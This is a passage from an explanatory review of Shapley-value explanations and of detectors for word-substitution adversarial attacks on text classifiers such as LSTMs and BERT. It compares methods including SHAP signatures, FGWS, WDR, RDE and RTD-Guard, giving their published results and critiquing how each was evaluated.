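| KernelSHAP, 200 subsets | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 subsets | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33.4 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 subsets | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123.3 |
| Random orders, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.4 | 183.7 |

With 200 subsets, the two runs shared only about one of their five highest-ranked words. Results were somewhat better on MNLI's shorter texts, where 2,000 subsets gave a correlation of 0.52. Stability generally fell as texts got longer, and the drop was already noticeable at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that a few words or phrases strongly affect the label, and that a small sample of subsets can miss important combinations of them.

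These differences come only from the sampling, since a classifier always gives the same output for the same text. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that randomness in a language model's answers adds a second source of variation, and that the Shapley values may then not sum to the total they should.

### Faster estimates

Amortised estimation does most of the computation during training. Yang and colleagues computed Shapley values for a set of reviews, using 25 random orders per review, and trained a second BERT model to predict these values from the text. The trained model estimates the values for a new review in under 0.05 seconds, up to 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 subsets. On Yelp, its estimates had a correlation of 0.61 with the values from random orders, compared with 0.24 for KernelSHAP with 200 subsets and 0.70 for KernelSHAP with 8,000 subsets.

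About 5,000 training reviews were enough for good results. At the speed in the table, computing their Shapley values would take almost 11 days on one graphics processor, and each new classifier generally needs its own training set. Yang and colleagues note that the predictor may miss important rare words. This could be a serious weakness on altered texts, because attacks often insert rare synonyms.

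*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models that answer questions about images. Its estimator is 187 times faster than KernelSHAP, but it reads the model's internal states, so black-box access is not enough.

Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, save time in a different way, for classifiers that already use random masking as a defence. Such a classifier labels perhaps 1,000 versions of a text, each with 80% of the words masked, and takes a majority vote. KernelSHAP with 1,000 subsets would need a new vote for each subset, or a million runs. EnsembleSHAP reuses the original votes. In a text of d words, the score of a word is

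(1/d) × the share of versions containing the word that voted for the winning label

This takes about 0.03 seconds more. The scores add up to the winning label's share of the vote and rank the words in the same order as the Shapley values for the vote. But the scores lack the null-player property, so even an irrelevant word usually gets a positive score.

Wang and Jia tested the scores on texts that TextFooler had altered. Deleting the 10% of words with the highest scores changed the label of 98% of IMDb reviews and 68% of SST-2 sentences. The figures for Shapley values were 84.5% and 60%, but Wang and Jia computed the Shapley values for the underlying classifier rather than for the vote, which puts Shapley values at a disadvantage in this comparison.

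EnsembleSHAP can also guarantee that some of the altered words will appear among the highest-scoring ones. An attacker can change only the votes on versions that contain an altered word, so a successful attack tends to raise the scores of those words. The guarantee weakens as the attacker changes more words, and it applies only to classifiers that vote in this way.

### The model's reasons, right or wrong

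A Shapley value describes how a model responds to a word, whether or not the response is justified. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained a RoBERTa classifier to detect toxic comments and tested it on 4,000 comments. It was right 94% of the time but flagged 118 harmless comments as toxic. In some of the harmless comments they examined, SHAP gave most of the weight to a single swear word or political term. The values helped to explain these mistakes but did not identify them as mistakes. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often the pattern occurs.

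Like deletion scores, Shapley values compare a word with its absence, so an attacker cannot learn from a high value for "worst" whether replacing it with "tough" would change the label. If "silly" has a high value for the positive class in an altered review, the classifier treats "silly" as praise, though a reader might not. Some detectors look for unusual classifier responses like this.

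## How well do Shapley values reveal an attack?

A detector based on Shapley values uses only the values that explain the classifier's prediction, not the image or text itself, to label an input as altered or unaltered. Such detectors have performed very well on images. On text, they correctly labeled between 77% and 96% of examples, depending on the dataset. However, the text result comes from one attack on one older type of classifier, and the classifier's confidence alone might have revealed the attacks just as well.

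### Mixed evidence in altered images

Fidel and colleagues first developed the method for images. They based it on the distinction between robust and non-robust features, which Ilyas and colleagues had used to explain why adversarial examples exist. A robust feature predicts a class and is hard to change, like the wheels and windows of a car. A non-robust feature also predicts the class, but it is a seemingly random pattern that people don't notice and small pixel changes can add or remove.

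An attack with a small budget cannot erase a car's wheels, so it works mainly on the non-robust features. The classifier may then label the car as a cat because of non-robust cat features, although the robust car features are still in the image. Fidel and colleagues expected the contributions behind such a prediction to differ from those behind an ordinary one.

They computed SHAP values for the units in the layer just before the output, rather than the pixels, because these units respond to high-level features. Their classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 64 such units. Each unit gets one value per class, which measures how much the unit pushed the classifier towards or away from that class. Together, the 640 values form the image's SHAP signature.

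In one example from Fidel and colleagues, PGD altered an image of a car so that the classifier classified it as a cat. They drew each signature as a grid with a row for each unit and a column for each class. An ordinary car's signature had five prominent rows, with large positive values for "automobile" and "truck", while the signatures of ordinary cats shared a patch of positive values elsewhere. The altered car's signature kept two of the five rows and gained part of the cats' patch. Fidel and colleagues suggest that the two remaining rows reflect robust car features and the three lost rows reflect non-robust ones, but they call this speculation.

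The detector is a network with three hidden layers that learned to separate the signatures of attacked images from those of unaltered ones. For training, images were picked at random and each was attacked with a random method, norm, settings and target class. The result was kept if the classifier then predicted the target class.

| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST (handwritten digits) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy | 93.39% | 99.25% |
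| Values per signature | 640 | 1,280 |
| Altered images in the test set | 7,995 | 9,679 |
| Unaltered images in the test set | 9,339 | 9,910 |
| AUC, attacks included in training | 0.966 | 0.967 |
| AUC, attacks left out of training | 0.965 | 0.973 |

For the last row, Fidel and colleagues left out one combination of attack and norm at a time, trained the detector on the others and tested it on the missing one. The AUC hardly changed. But the detector could still have trained on similar attacks, such as PGD under one norm when it was tested on PGD under another. The result is good evidence that the detector recognizes variants of familiar attacks, but weaker evidence that it would recognize a new kind.

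The choice of unaltered images may also have made the task easier. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, and a classifier with 93.39% accuracy labels exactly 9,339 of them correctly. Fidel and colleagues therefore seem to have tested only unaltered images that the classifier labelled correctly, while it had mislabelled every altered image. A detector could do well on such a test by separating wrong predictions from right ones. An ordinary mistake, such as labelling an unaltered image of a truck as a car, might also produce a mixed signature, and the AUC doesn't show whether the detector would flag it.

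### Simpler attributions also work

A detector can identify altered images without Shapley values. *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) applies to pixels the kind of score that TextFooler uses to rank words. It masks one pixel value at a time and measures how much the probability of the predicted class falls.

Yang, Chen and colleagues found that these scores are more spread out for altered images than for unaltered ones. They measured the spread by the interquartile range, the width of the interval containing the middle half of the scores. For example, if the middle half lies between −0.001 and 0.002 for an image and between −0.02 and 0.03 for an altered version, the ranges are 0.003 and 0.05, and a simple threshold can separate the two. They conjecture that attacks tend to push images into unstable regions, where small changes have large effects on the output.

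This simple version fails on altered images that the classifier mislabels with high confidence. ML-LOO therefore also measures the spread for units in the middle layers, where such images still show signs of uncertainty. It combines the measurements using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet classifier, ML-LOO's AUC ranged from 0.981 to 0.999 across six attacks.

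A detector with a high AUC can still miss most attacks when its false positive rate must be low. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.958 against one strong attack on a DenseNet network. It caught 88% of the altered images at a false positive rate of 10%, but only 7% at a rate of 1%. A service that receives few attacks would need the lower rate to avoid too many false alarms.

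Yang, Chen and colleagues tried several attribution methods and got the best results from masking one value at a time. Fidel and colleagues did not compare SHAP with simpler attributions, so their success does not show that averaging over many feature orders helps.

Saito and Wang (2019), in *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks*, reached even higher accuracy with SHAP values of pixels. They used 10,000 pairs of altered and unaltered photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and held out 20% for testing. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, correctly identified 99.81% to 99.87% of the test images. Logistic regression reached about 99%.

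Saito and Wang's altered images had smaller attributions than the unaltered ones, whereas Yang, Chen and colleagues found that altered images had a wider spread of attributions. The two studies used different attribution methods, but the strength of the attacks may also explain the difference. In one of Saito and Wang's examples, an altered picture of an elephant was classified as a ping-pong ball with 99.21% confidence, whereas a wider spread is typical of images that have only just crossed into the wrong class. A rule such as "altered images have larger attributions" would therefore fail on some attacks. A trained detector can learn either pattern, but only if its training set contains attacks that produce it.

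Saito and Wang used only versions of one attack, an iterated form of FGSM, and set ε to 0.1. If their pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a single step was more than three times as large as the 8/255 changes that people usually noticed in the bird photographs. Their near-perfect accuracy may therefore be due to unusually large changes.

### From units to words

Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, adapted the method of Fidel and colleagues to text. They built a separate detector for each of four datasets:

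1. They trained a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text in both directions, until its accuracy was satisfactory, usually around 90%. They cut or padded every text to 100 tokens.
2. They attacked the classifier with PWWS, which replaces words with WordNet synonyms until the label changes.
3. They used DeepSHAP, the fast white-box approximation, to compute a value for every token and class. A signature has 200 values for two classes and 400 for the four classes of AG News.
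4. They combined equal numbers of altered and unaltered signatures, used 80% of them to train detectors and tested the detectors on the rest.

They tried three kinds of detector: a small neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups. To check a new text, they run it through the classifier and DeepSHAP, then give the detector the resulting numbers but not the words.

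One example is an unfavourable IMDb review. The classifier gave reviews an average probability of about 0.48 of being positive. The words in this review lowered that to 0.01, so their Shapley values add up to −0.47. PWWS then replaced most of the words that had negative Shapley values. This changed the contributions so much that the classifier labelled the altered review positive.

The table shows F1 scores, which equal the detectors' accuracy here to two decimal places. It also includes frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS), an earlier detector by Mozes and colleagues that uses word frequency.

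| Dataset | Signatures | Neural network | Random forest | SVM | FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | – |
| IMDb | 3,580 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| SST-2 | 3,162 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Yelp | 940 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 | – |

No detector was best on every dataset, so quoting the best score for each dataset slightly overstates how well a single detector would do. The Yelp result is also uncertain because its test set contained only 188 signatures. An accuracy of 94% means about 11 errors, and chance alone could move the figure by about 3 percentage points in either direction.

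SST-2 was clearly the hardest dataset. The reason is more likely that its texts are single sentences than that the dataset is small, because the IMDb set was only slightly larger. A 20-word sentence leaves about 80 of the 100 positions filled with padding, so the detector has values for only about 20 words. An average IMDb review, at 215 words, fills every position. The classifier reads less than half of it, but the attack can change the label only by changing words in that part, and the detector has a value for each of those words.

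The text signatures also differ from the image signatures of Fidel and colleagues in what each number represents. Each number in an image signature belongs to a fixed unit of the classifier that responds to the same features in every picture, whereas each number in a text signature belongs to a position, such as the 17th token, which can be any word. The detector can therefore learn only patterns in the size, direction and position of the contributions. It cannot learn, for example, that signs of praise and criticism appear together in an unusual combination of words. Huber and colleagues chose to explain the words because attackers change words, but the account of robust and non-robust features no longer applies directly.

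### Shapley values or confidence?

A linear SVM, which can use only a weighted sum of the Shapley values, scored 0.67 on AG News, compared with 0.90 for an SVM that can draw curved boundaries. Altered texts therefore differ in more than having higher or lower values at certain positions. The attack may leave a more complicated pattern among the words, as Huber and colleagues believe, but the classifier's confidence could also explain the gap.

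The Shapley values of a text add up to the classifier's output minus its average output. DeepSHAP only approximates the individual values, but their sum still shows roughly how confident the classifier was. PWWS stops as soon as the label changes, so the classifier may be only modestly confident in the wrong class for many PWWS texts.

Suppose the average output for "positive" is 0.5. The Shapley values of a review might add up to 0.48 if the classifier confidently calls it positive, and to −0.48 if it confidently calls it negative. If an altered review has an output of 0.55, its values add up to 0.05. A nonlinear detector could identify it because the total is close to zero, but a linear one could not, because the altered reviews lie between the two groups of unaltered ones. The classifier's confidence would then account for at least part of the gap between the two SVMs.

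Confidence cannot identify every altered text, because some substitutions produce very confident mistakes, as in the "tough trash" review. Training a second detector on the classifier's probabilities alone would show whether Shapley values improve detection beyond what those probabilities allow. Huber and colleagues report no such comparison. They did add the predicted class to the signature, which changed none of the F1 scores on AG News, but the class alone doesn't show how confident the classifier was.

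Their plot of the signatures can be interpreted in the same two ways. They made it with UMAP, a program that arranges long lists of numbers in two dimensions so that similar lists lie close together. The unaltered AG News texts formed four clusters, one for each class. Most of the altered texts formed a single separate cluster, whatever their original class. Fidel and colleagues had seen the same pattern on CIFAR-10, with ten clusters of unaltered images and one of altered images.

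Huber and colleagues take the cluster as a sign that explanations contain information that separates attacks from ordinary texts. They also think it explains why fairly simple detectors succeed. But texts with uncertain predictions could also cluster together, because their values would be less extreme for every class.

The choice of unaltered texts could matter here, as it did for images. An attack changes a text that the classifier labels correctly so that the classifier mislabels it. Each dataset contains equal numbers of unaltered and altered signatures. If the unaltered texts are the originals of the altered ones, as the equal numbers suggest, the datasets contain no ordinary texts that the classifier mislabeled. In use, the detector would have to handle many. A classifier with 90% accuracy mislabels 100 of every 1,000 ordinary texts, so if only 10 altered texts are mixed in with them,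 ordinary mistakes far outnumber successful attacks.

Huber and colleagues pair each text with an altered version, but do not report whether they kept both on the same side of the split between training and test data. Separating them might help a detector, because it would have seen most of a test text's values in training, or might mislead it, because the two versions have opposite labels. Splitting the data by original text would remove this uncertainty.

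### Comparisons with other defences

Huber and colleagues conclude that their method considerably outperforms FGWS, the previous best detector. Its best F1 is 19 points higher on IMDb and 14 points higher on SST-2. Both teams attacked a bidirectional LSTM with PWWS, so the comparison is reasonable as a first indication. But Huber and colleagues took the FGWS figures from the earlier paper instead of running both detectors on the same texts, so the classifiers and the altered texts differed. The 19-point gap is large, but part of it could come from these differences.

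They also compare their detectors with three methods that make the classifier itself more resistant. On IMDb, the best of these had an accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.96 for the detector. On AG News, the best reached 0.91, the same as the detector.

These accuracies measure different things. For a resistant classifier, accuracy is the share of attacked texts that it classifies correctly. For the detector, it is the share of texts that it correctly identifies as altered or unaltered. On AG News, guessing would be right 25% of the time for classification and 50% for detection. A resistant classifier also gives an answer that can be used directly, whereas after a detector flags a text, someone still has to find the correct class or the system has to reject the text.

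The balanced test sets also make the detectors look more precise than they would be where attacks are rare. If 1% of texts were altered and the IMDb detector correctly classified 96% of both altered and unaltered texts, only about one in five of its warnings would be correct. For the SST-2 detector, at 77%, about one warning in thirty would be correct.

### Training data and new datasets

The detectors can learn from a fairly small number of attacks. Huber and colleagues trained them on sets of 100 to 10,000 signatures. The random forest's F1 score improved little after about 3,000 signatures, and the neural network's after about 4,000. They name IMDb as the dataset in their discussion but AG News in the graph's caption. The results must come from AG News, because their IMDb set contained only 3,580 signatures in total.

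After the split, the other three datasets each had between 752 and 2,864 training signatures, fewer than the number at which the AG News scores stopped rising. More signatures might have improved the detectors for these datasets, especially SST-2.

Reusing a detector on another dataset would save the work of generating new attacks and explanations, but the detectors did poorly on datasets they weren't trained on. The detector trained on IMDb had an F1 score of 0.56 on SST-2, and the one trained on SST-2 scored 0.42 on IMDb. The detector trained on Yelp did better, scoring 0.71 on IMDb and 0.66 on SST-2.

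A program that flags every text in a balanced set has an F1 score of 0.67. The Yelp detector's F1 score was no better than this on SST-2 and only slightly better on IMDb. Huber and colleagues call the Yelp results promising because they come close to the FGWS scores, but without the accuracy or the false positive rate, the F1 scores are not enough to tell whether the detector had learned anything that applies to SST-2.

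Padding may explain the failures between IMDb and SST-2. Both datasets contain film reviews with the same two labels, but signatures from IMDb's full reviews fill all 100 positions, while those from SST-2's single sentences need padding. A detector trained on one dataset may respond to this difference when it receives signatures from the other. The classifiers may also matter, since each responds to words differently. Huber and colleagues describe their detector as independent of the classifier because the method can be applied to any model, but a new classifier would probably need a newly trained detector.

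### When the explanation is unreliable

The method assumes that an unusual explanation points to an attack, but explanations can also change for other reasons. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) shows that small changes to a text can greatly alter the explanation while the classifier's output stays similar. An honest writer who rewords a sentence might therefore change its signature without changing its label. Huber and colleagues tested only original texts and successful attacks, so they did not measure how often a harmless rewording triggers a warning.

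The same instability might help an attacker look for a substitution that changes the label but keeps the explanation ordinary. Neither Fidel and colleagues nor Huber and colleagues tested their detectors against an attacker who knew about them. Fidel and colleagues left such tests to later work and noted that they would be difficult because the SHAP computation is not differentiable, which rules out a direct gradient attack. This obstacle protects text classifiers less, because attacks such as PWWS need no gradients and could in principle query the detector along with the classifier.

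Detection could also be less reliable for a different kind of attack. Fidel and colleagues tested their detector on an attack left out of training, but Huber and colleagues trained and tested only on PWWS. They think negations and paraphrases of whole sentences are a likely weakness of their detector, because its signatures describe the effects of single words.

### From LSTMs to transformers

Huber and colleagues also left open whether their method works on transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT. Researchers have continued to study explanations as a sign of attack, among them Alhazmi, Aljubairy and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretability of Deep Learning Models Detect Textual Adversarial Distribution?*

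On BERT and RoBERTa, detectors that use SHAP values have done much worse than on the LSTM. They correctly sorted between 64% and 78% of texts from the same four datasets and wrongly flagged between 14.5% and 35% of the unaltered ones. The gap may be due to the training data as well as the type of classifier. These detectors learned from about 1,000 altered texts, which is fewer than the AG News detectors needed. The altered texts also came from three different attacks, one of which makes typos, and a mixture of attacks is harder to learn than PWWS alone.

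The values also took 10 to 26 seconds per text to compute. At 20 seconds each, checking 1,000 reviews one after another would take more than five and a half hours.

Attacks on transformers do leave traces that a detector can use. Some detectors combined word frequencies with gradients and attention weights, which indicate how strongly a transformer connects each token to the others. On the same datasets and classifiers, these detectors were right about 86% to 95% of the time, and computing the features took only about a tenth of a second per text. Because they also used word frequencies, their advantage does not come from better explanations alone.

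## What other signs do substituted words leave?

Substituted words tend to be rarer than the words they replace, fit their context less well, and have an unusually strong influence on the prediction. Detectors that use these signs often catch more than 90% of altered texts while flagging about 10% of unaltered ones. They do worse on single sentences, and when attacks are rare, nearly all their warnings are false.

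### Rarer words

Most synonyms of a common word are less common than the word itself. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) counted how often replaced words and their substitutes occurred in a classifier's training data. When PWWS attacked RoBERTa on IMDb, the replaced words had typically occurred about 1,000 times and their substitutes about 80 times.

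This gap appears even when an attack doesn't select for rare words. When Mozes and colleagues replaced randomly chosen words with random WordNet synonyms, the typical count fell even further, from about 2,000 to 30. A rare word is therefore a sign of substitution in general, but a writer with an unusual vocabulary can also use rare words.

Their detector, frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS), also checks how the classifier reacts to more common words:

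1. It finds every word that is rarer in the training data than a threshold δ.
2. It replaces each of these words with the most frequent similar word, taken from WordNet or from neighbouring embeddings.
3. It flags the text if the probability of the class that the classifier first predicted, y, falls by more than a threshold γ:

P(y | x) − P(y | x′) > γ

In one example, the PWWS attack changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and RoBERTa's label changed from positive (99.9%) to negative (56.3%). The FGWS detector then replaced "impertinent" with "smart" and "odoriferous" with "sweet", which happened to restore the original text. The probability of "negative" fell from 56.3% to 0.1%.

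Mozes and colleagues set γ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of unaltered validation texts. On IMDb, FGWS caught 76.4% of the texts altered by PWWS. DISP, an earlier detector that uses one trained model to find suspicious words and another to restore them, caught 66.2% at almost the same false positive rate. On SST-2, which consists of single sentences, FGWS caught 65.6% and DISP caught 59.6%.

FGWS is much weaker when the substitutes are common words, as they often are in BAE, which takes its substitutes from BERT. In tests by Mosca and colleagues on DistilBERT, FGWS caught 82.7% of PWWS's IMDb texts but only 50.2% of BAE's. On Rotten Tomatoes, it caught 18.5% of BAE's texts. Mozes and colleagues also tried limiting attacks to substitutes as frequent as the original words. This weakened the attacks considerably because they had fewer words to choose from, but it remained an open question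 whether FGWS would catch the successful ones.

### The effect of removing one word

An attack changes the label by replacing a few words, so the new label should depend heavily on them. Mosca and colleagues measure this dependence with the word-level differential reaction (WDR):

WDR(xᵢ) = f(x∖xᵢ)_y* − max f(x∖xᵢ)_y

Here y* is the class the classifier predicts for the full text, and the maximum is over all other classes y. The term f(x∖xᵢ)_y is the logit of class y after an unknown-word token replaces word xᵢ. The score is positive if the prediction stays the same without the word and negative if it changes.

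The next table gives the scores for the "worst trash" review and its altered version. The first row shows the predicted class's lead when no word is missing.

| Word removed | Original review | Altered review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Removing "worst" from the original review halves the negative class's lead but doesn't change the label. Removing either "tough" or "silly" from the altered review restores the correct label. Removing "absolutely", which the attack didn't change, barely affects the original prediction but cuts the altered prediction's lead from 4.02 to 0.79.

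The detector sorts a text's scores by size and passes them to XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees. Sorting discards the words' positions, and the scores have the same form for any number of classes. A detector trained on one dataset can therefore work on others, which the Shapley detectors for text generally could not do. After training on 3,000 IMDb texts, half of them altered by PWWS, it had an F1 score of 93.1% on AG News.

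Mosca and colleagues then used SHAP to explain the detector itself. The first three scores in the sorted list had the most influence on its output, which makes sense if most attacks need to replace only two or three words.

WDR had a higher F1 score than FGWS in 22 of 28 tests with different classifiers, datasets and attacks, and averaged 9 points higher. The gap was widest for BAE. On Rotten Tomatoes, however, WDR scored only 74.1% against PWWS, compared with 78.9% for FGWS. A short sentence may contain only one or two words that reveal its sentiment, so removing an ordinary word can also change the prediction. WDR still caught 85.1% of the altered sentences, so its low F1 score comes mainly from false alarms. The two figures imply that it flagged more than a third of the unaltered sentences.

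Gradients can measure a word's influence without removing it. The detector TextShield (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calculates four gradient-based scores for each word. Each set of scores goes to its own LSTM, and a final layer combines the four outputs. In 12 tests on BERT, TextShield's F1 scores ranged from 89.9% to 97.5% and were always 1 to 5 points higher than WDR's. For each test, Shen and colleagues trained TextShield without the attack used in that test, which makes the result more convincing. But they took the figures for WDR and FGWS from earlier work instead of running all three detectors on the same texts.

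To find the correct label for a text it has flagged, TextShield also replaces the most influential words with their most frequent synonyms and classifies the text again. TextFooler had cut BERT's accuracy on IMDb reviews to 28.0%. TextShield raised it to 86.5%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.3% to 88.3%.

### Unusual positions inside the classifier

Some detectors examine the classifier's internal numbers, an approach that researchers first used for images. Just before its output layer, BERT represents each text as 768 numbers, or features, which a detector can treat as coordinates. Texts of the same class tend to lie close together. An altered text may lie outside the usual region of the class that BERT assigns to it.

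Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, describe each class's region with a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution extended to many dimensions. The likelihood of a text with features z is proportional to

exp(−½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

where μ is the average of the class's training texts and Σ describes how widely they spread in each direction. For example, suppose a class has two independent features with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A text 2 units from the average along the first feature is one standard deviation away, and its likelihood is exp(−0.5), or 61% of the maximum. A text 2 units away along the second is four standard deviations away, and its likelihood is exp(−8), or 0.03% of the maximum. The detector flags texts with a low likelihood, so it needs no examples of attacks.

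With 768 features, the covariance matrix Σ is hard to estimate. Yoo and colleagues found that the training texts hardly varied in some directions, so dividing by the spread greatly magnified small errors. Their robust density estimation (RDE) first reduces the features to the most informative combinations, then fits the Gaussian to the texts that lie closest together and ignores outliers. RDE had the best AUC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier.

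The two extra steps can make a large difference. When Zhu and colleagues later ran tests on Yelp, RDE had an AUC of at least 0.94, while a version of the older image method without these steps had an AUC of about 0.66.

Another image method measures how the distances to a text's nearest neighbours grow. Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, applied this measure, called local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), to BERT:

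LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / rₖ)]⁻¹

Here rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest of k neighbours. The LID is 1.4 if three neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 4, and 7.1 if they are at 3, 3.5 and 4. A high value suggests that a text lies apart from the others. The detector calculates the LID at each of BERT's 12 layers and learns from examples which patterns of values indicate an attack.

LID's accuracy was usually near or above 90% on images but averaged about 77% on text across typos, word substitutions and paraphrases. For word substitutions alone, it was 84.1% on IMDb and 58.5% on MNLI. Liu and colleagues designed a second detector, MDRE, which uses each of four language models to measure the distance from a text to the nearest training text with the same predicted label. On the same word-substitution texts, MDRE was more accurate than LID on MNLI (63.2%) but less accurate on IMDb (75.6%).

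Their experiments also suggest a simpler sign, disagreement between two copies of a classifier. They trained a second BERT classifier on the same data, changing only the random seed. Of the altered texts that had fooled the first classifier, the second correctly labelled 70.0% of those from IMDb and 68.6% of those from MNLI. Checking for disagreement would therefore reveal most of these attacks, although copies also disagree about some ordinary texts. Liu and colleagues did not test this as a detector.

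### Unstable predictions

Many altered texts lie just inside the wrong class. The detector UAPAD, from *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (2023), tests for this by adding one fixed vector to the embeddings of every text. The vector is a universal adversarial perturbation, one that can cause errors on many inputs. At the right strength, it changes the label of many altered texts but few ordinary ones, so UAPAD flags a text if its label changes. UAPAD does not need to learn from altered texts, but the best strength differs widely between classifiers.

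Guided perturbation sensitivity (GPS) measures instability in the text's representation instead of its label. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, use gradients to find the 20 most influential words and mask them one at a time. The sensitivity of a word is

sₖ = 1 − cos(e, eₖ)

where e represents the whole text and eₖ represents it with word k masked. Masking "awful" in "The film was severely awful" gives a sensitivity of 0.014. After an attack replaced "awful" with "terrible", masking the new word gives 0.028. An LSTM then judges each text from its sensitivity and gradient scores, in the order of the words.

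On average, altered texts were 1.89 times as sensitive as unaltered ones. But masking random words gave almost the same ratio, 1.88. The instability therefore seems to affect the whole text, as in the altered "worst trash" review, where removing "absolutely" had a large effect.

GPS still detected attacks better when it chose words by gradient than when it chose them at random, with an average accuracy of 86.3% against 74.6% over 12 tests with word substitutions. The gradient version also passes the gradient scores to the detector, while the random version gives every chosen word the same score. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the scores and not from the choice of words.

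GPS was right on more than 85% of texts in 13 of 18 tests, including all six with TextFooler but only one of six with BERT-Attack. On word substitutions, it was hardly better than an existing detector, which averaged 86.0%. That detector measures how much small changes to the embeddings can raise the loss. Most of GPS's advantage came from tests with typos. Tuck and Verma rebuilt TextShield because they could not obtain its code, and their version averaged 83.6%.

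Detectors trained on one attack didn't always detect another. GPS had an F1 score of 0.839 on BERT-Attack after training on TextFooler, but 0.649 after training on typos, which is lower than the 0.67 from flagging every text.

### Words that do not fit

A language model can estimate how unusual a text is, usually by measuring perplexity, which is high when the model gives the words low probability. But people also write unusual sentences, and one or two odd words may barely change the score for a whole text.

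Zhu and colleagues look for the odd words themselves. Their detector, RTD-Guard, uses ELECTRA, a model trained on replaced token detection (RTD). During that training, a second model replaces some of the tokens in ordinary text with plausible alternatives, and ELECTRA learns to identify the replacements. A word-substitution attack makes similar changes, so RTD-Guard uses ELECTRA without further training:

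1. ELECTRA estimates the probability that each token is a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It runs the classifier on the text with and without the masks and squares the change in the probability of the class first predicted.
4. It flags the text if the result is above 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3 in the probability.

In one example, an attack replaced "fraud squad chief" with "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an email scam, and BERT's label changed from science and technology (97% confidence) to world news (54%). After RTD-Guard masked the suspicious tokens, the label returned to science and technology with 96% confidence. RTD-Guard doesn't have to find every altered word to correct the label. In a report on an Olympic cycling race, masking 5 of the 11 altered words restored the label "sports".

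The table shows the percentage of altered texts that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 10%, averaged over AG News, IMDb and Yelp. The attacks targeted BERT. The adjusted TextFooler is the version with the stricter limits based on people's ratings. GradMask masks the one or two words with the largest gradients and measures the change in confidence. The last column gives each detector's time for 2,444 news texts.

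| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | Adjusted TextFooler | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 51.1 | 45.7 | 21.5 | 23.3 | 123 |
| FGWS | 83.9 | 89.4 | 63.2 | 72.1 | 78 |
| RDE | 96.1 | 87.2 | 91.0 | 94.3 | 64 |
| WDR | 97.4 | 93.7 | 94.6 | 97.4 | 384 |
| GradMask | 96.6 | 92.3 | 93.2 | 98.4 | 168 |
| RTD-Guard | 98.4 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 35 |

People have trouble spotting texts altered by the adjusted TextFooler, and a detector based on perplexity caught less than a quarter of them. Detectors that also use the classifier's output did much better. Stricter limits on wording can make an altered text look more natural, but the new words must still change the classifier's prediction.

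RTD-Guard had the best results in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and attack, though its lead over WDR was often small. It was about 11 times faster than WDR because it runs the classifier only twice per text. However, it also has to run ELECTRA, and the version in the table has 335 million parameters, about three times as many as the BERT classifier. A version of ELECTRA with 14 million parameters also worked well, with AUCs between 0.951 and 0.984.

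These tests leave out single sentences, which are difficult for several other detectors. Yoo and colleagues included SST-2 in the benchmark, but Zhu and colleagues did not use that part. Half of the sentences in SST-2 have 16 words or fewer, so masking five tokens could remove a third of a sentence or more. RTD-Guard also needs a version of ELECTRA trained on the language of the text.

### Does a wrong label mislead the detector?

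WDR, TextShield and GPS all look for words that strongly influence the prediction. Zhu and colleagues argue that this can mislead a detector, because the attacker ranks words by their importance for the correct label, while the detector has only the wrong label to work from.

This argument is weak for tasks with two classes. The two probabilities add up to 1, so anything that lowers one raises the other by the same amount, and the words with the largest effects are the same for both labels. In the altered "worst trash" review, "tough" stands out even though WDR measures its effect on the wrong label. With more classes, the words with the largest effects can differ between labels.

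Tuck and Verma also found that gradients for the wrong label can locate altered words. In Yelp reviews where an attack had changed one to six words, the 20 words ranked highest by gradient included more than 80% of the altered ones. Choosing 20 words at random would find about 13% in a review of average length. The ranking became less reliable when an attack changed more words.

Zhu and colleagues' stronger argument is about unaltered texts. They accept that gradients tend to point to the altered words in an altered text. But in an ordinary review, the most influential words are the ones that express its opinion, such as "excellent" or "boring", and masking several of them changes the prediction and causes a false alarm. When they increased the number of masked words, GradMask's F1 score fell, mainly because the method flagged more unaltered texts. RTD-Guard masks the words that seem most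 out of place, which in ordinary text are often names and rare terms that matter little to the label, so its score stayed stable or improved.

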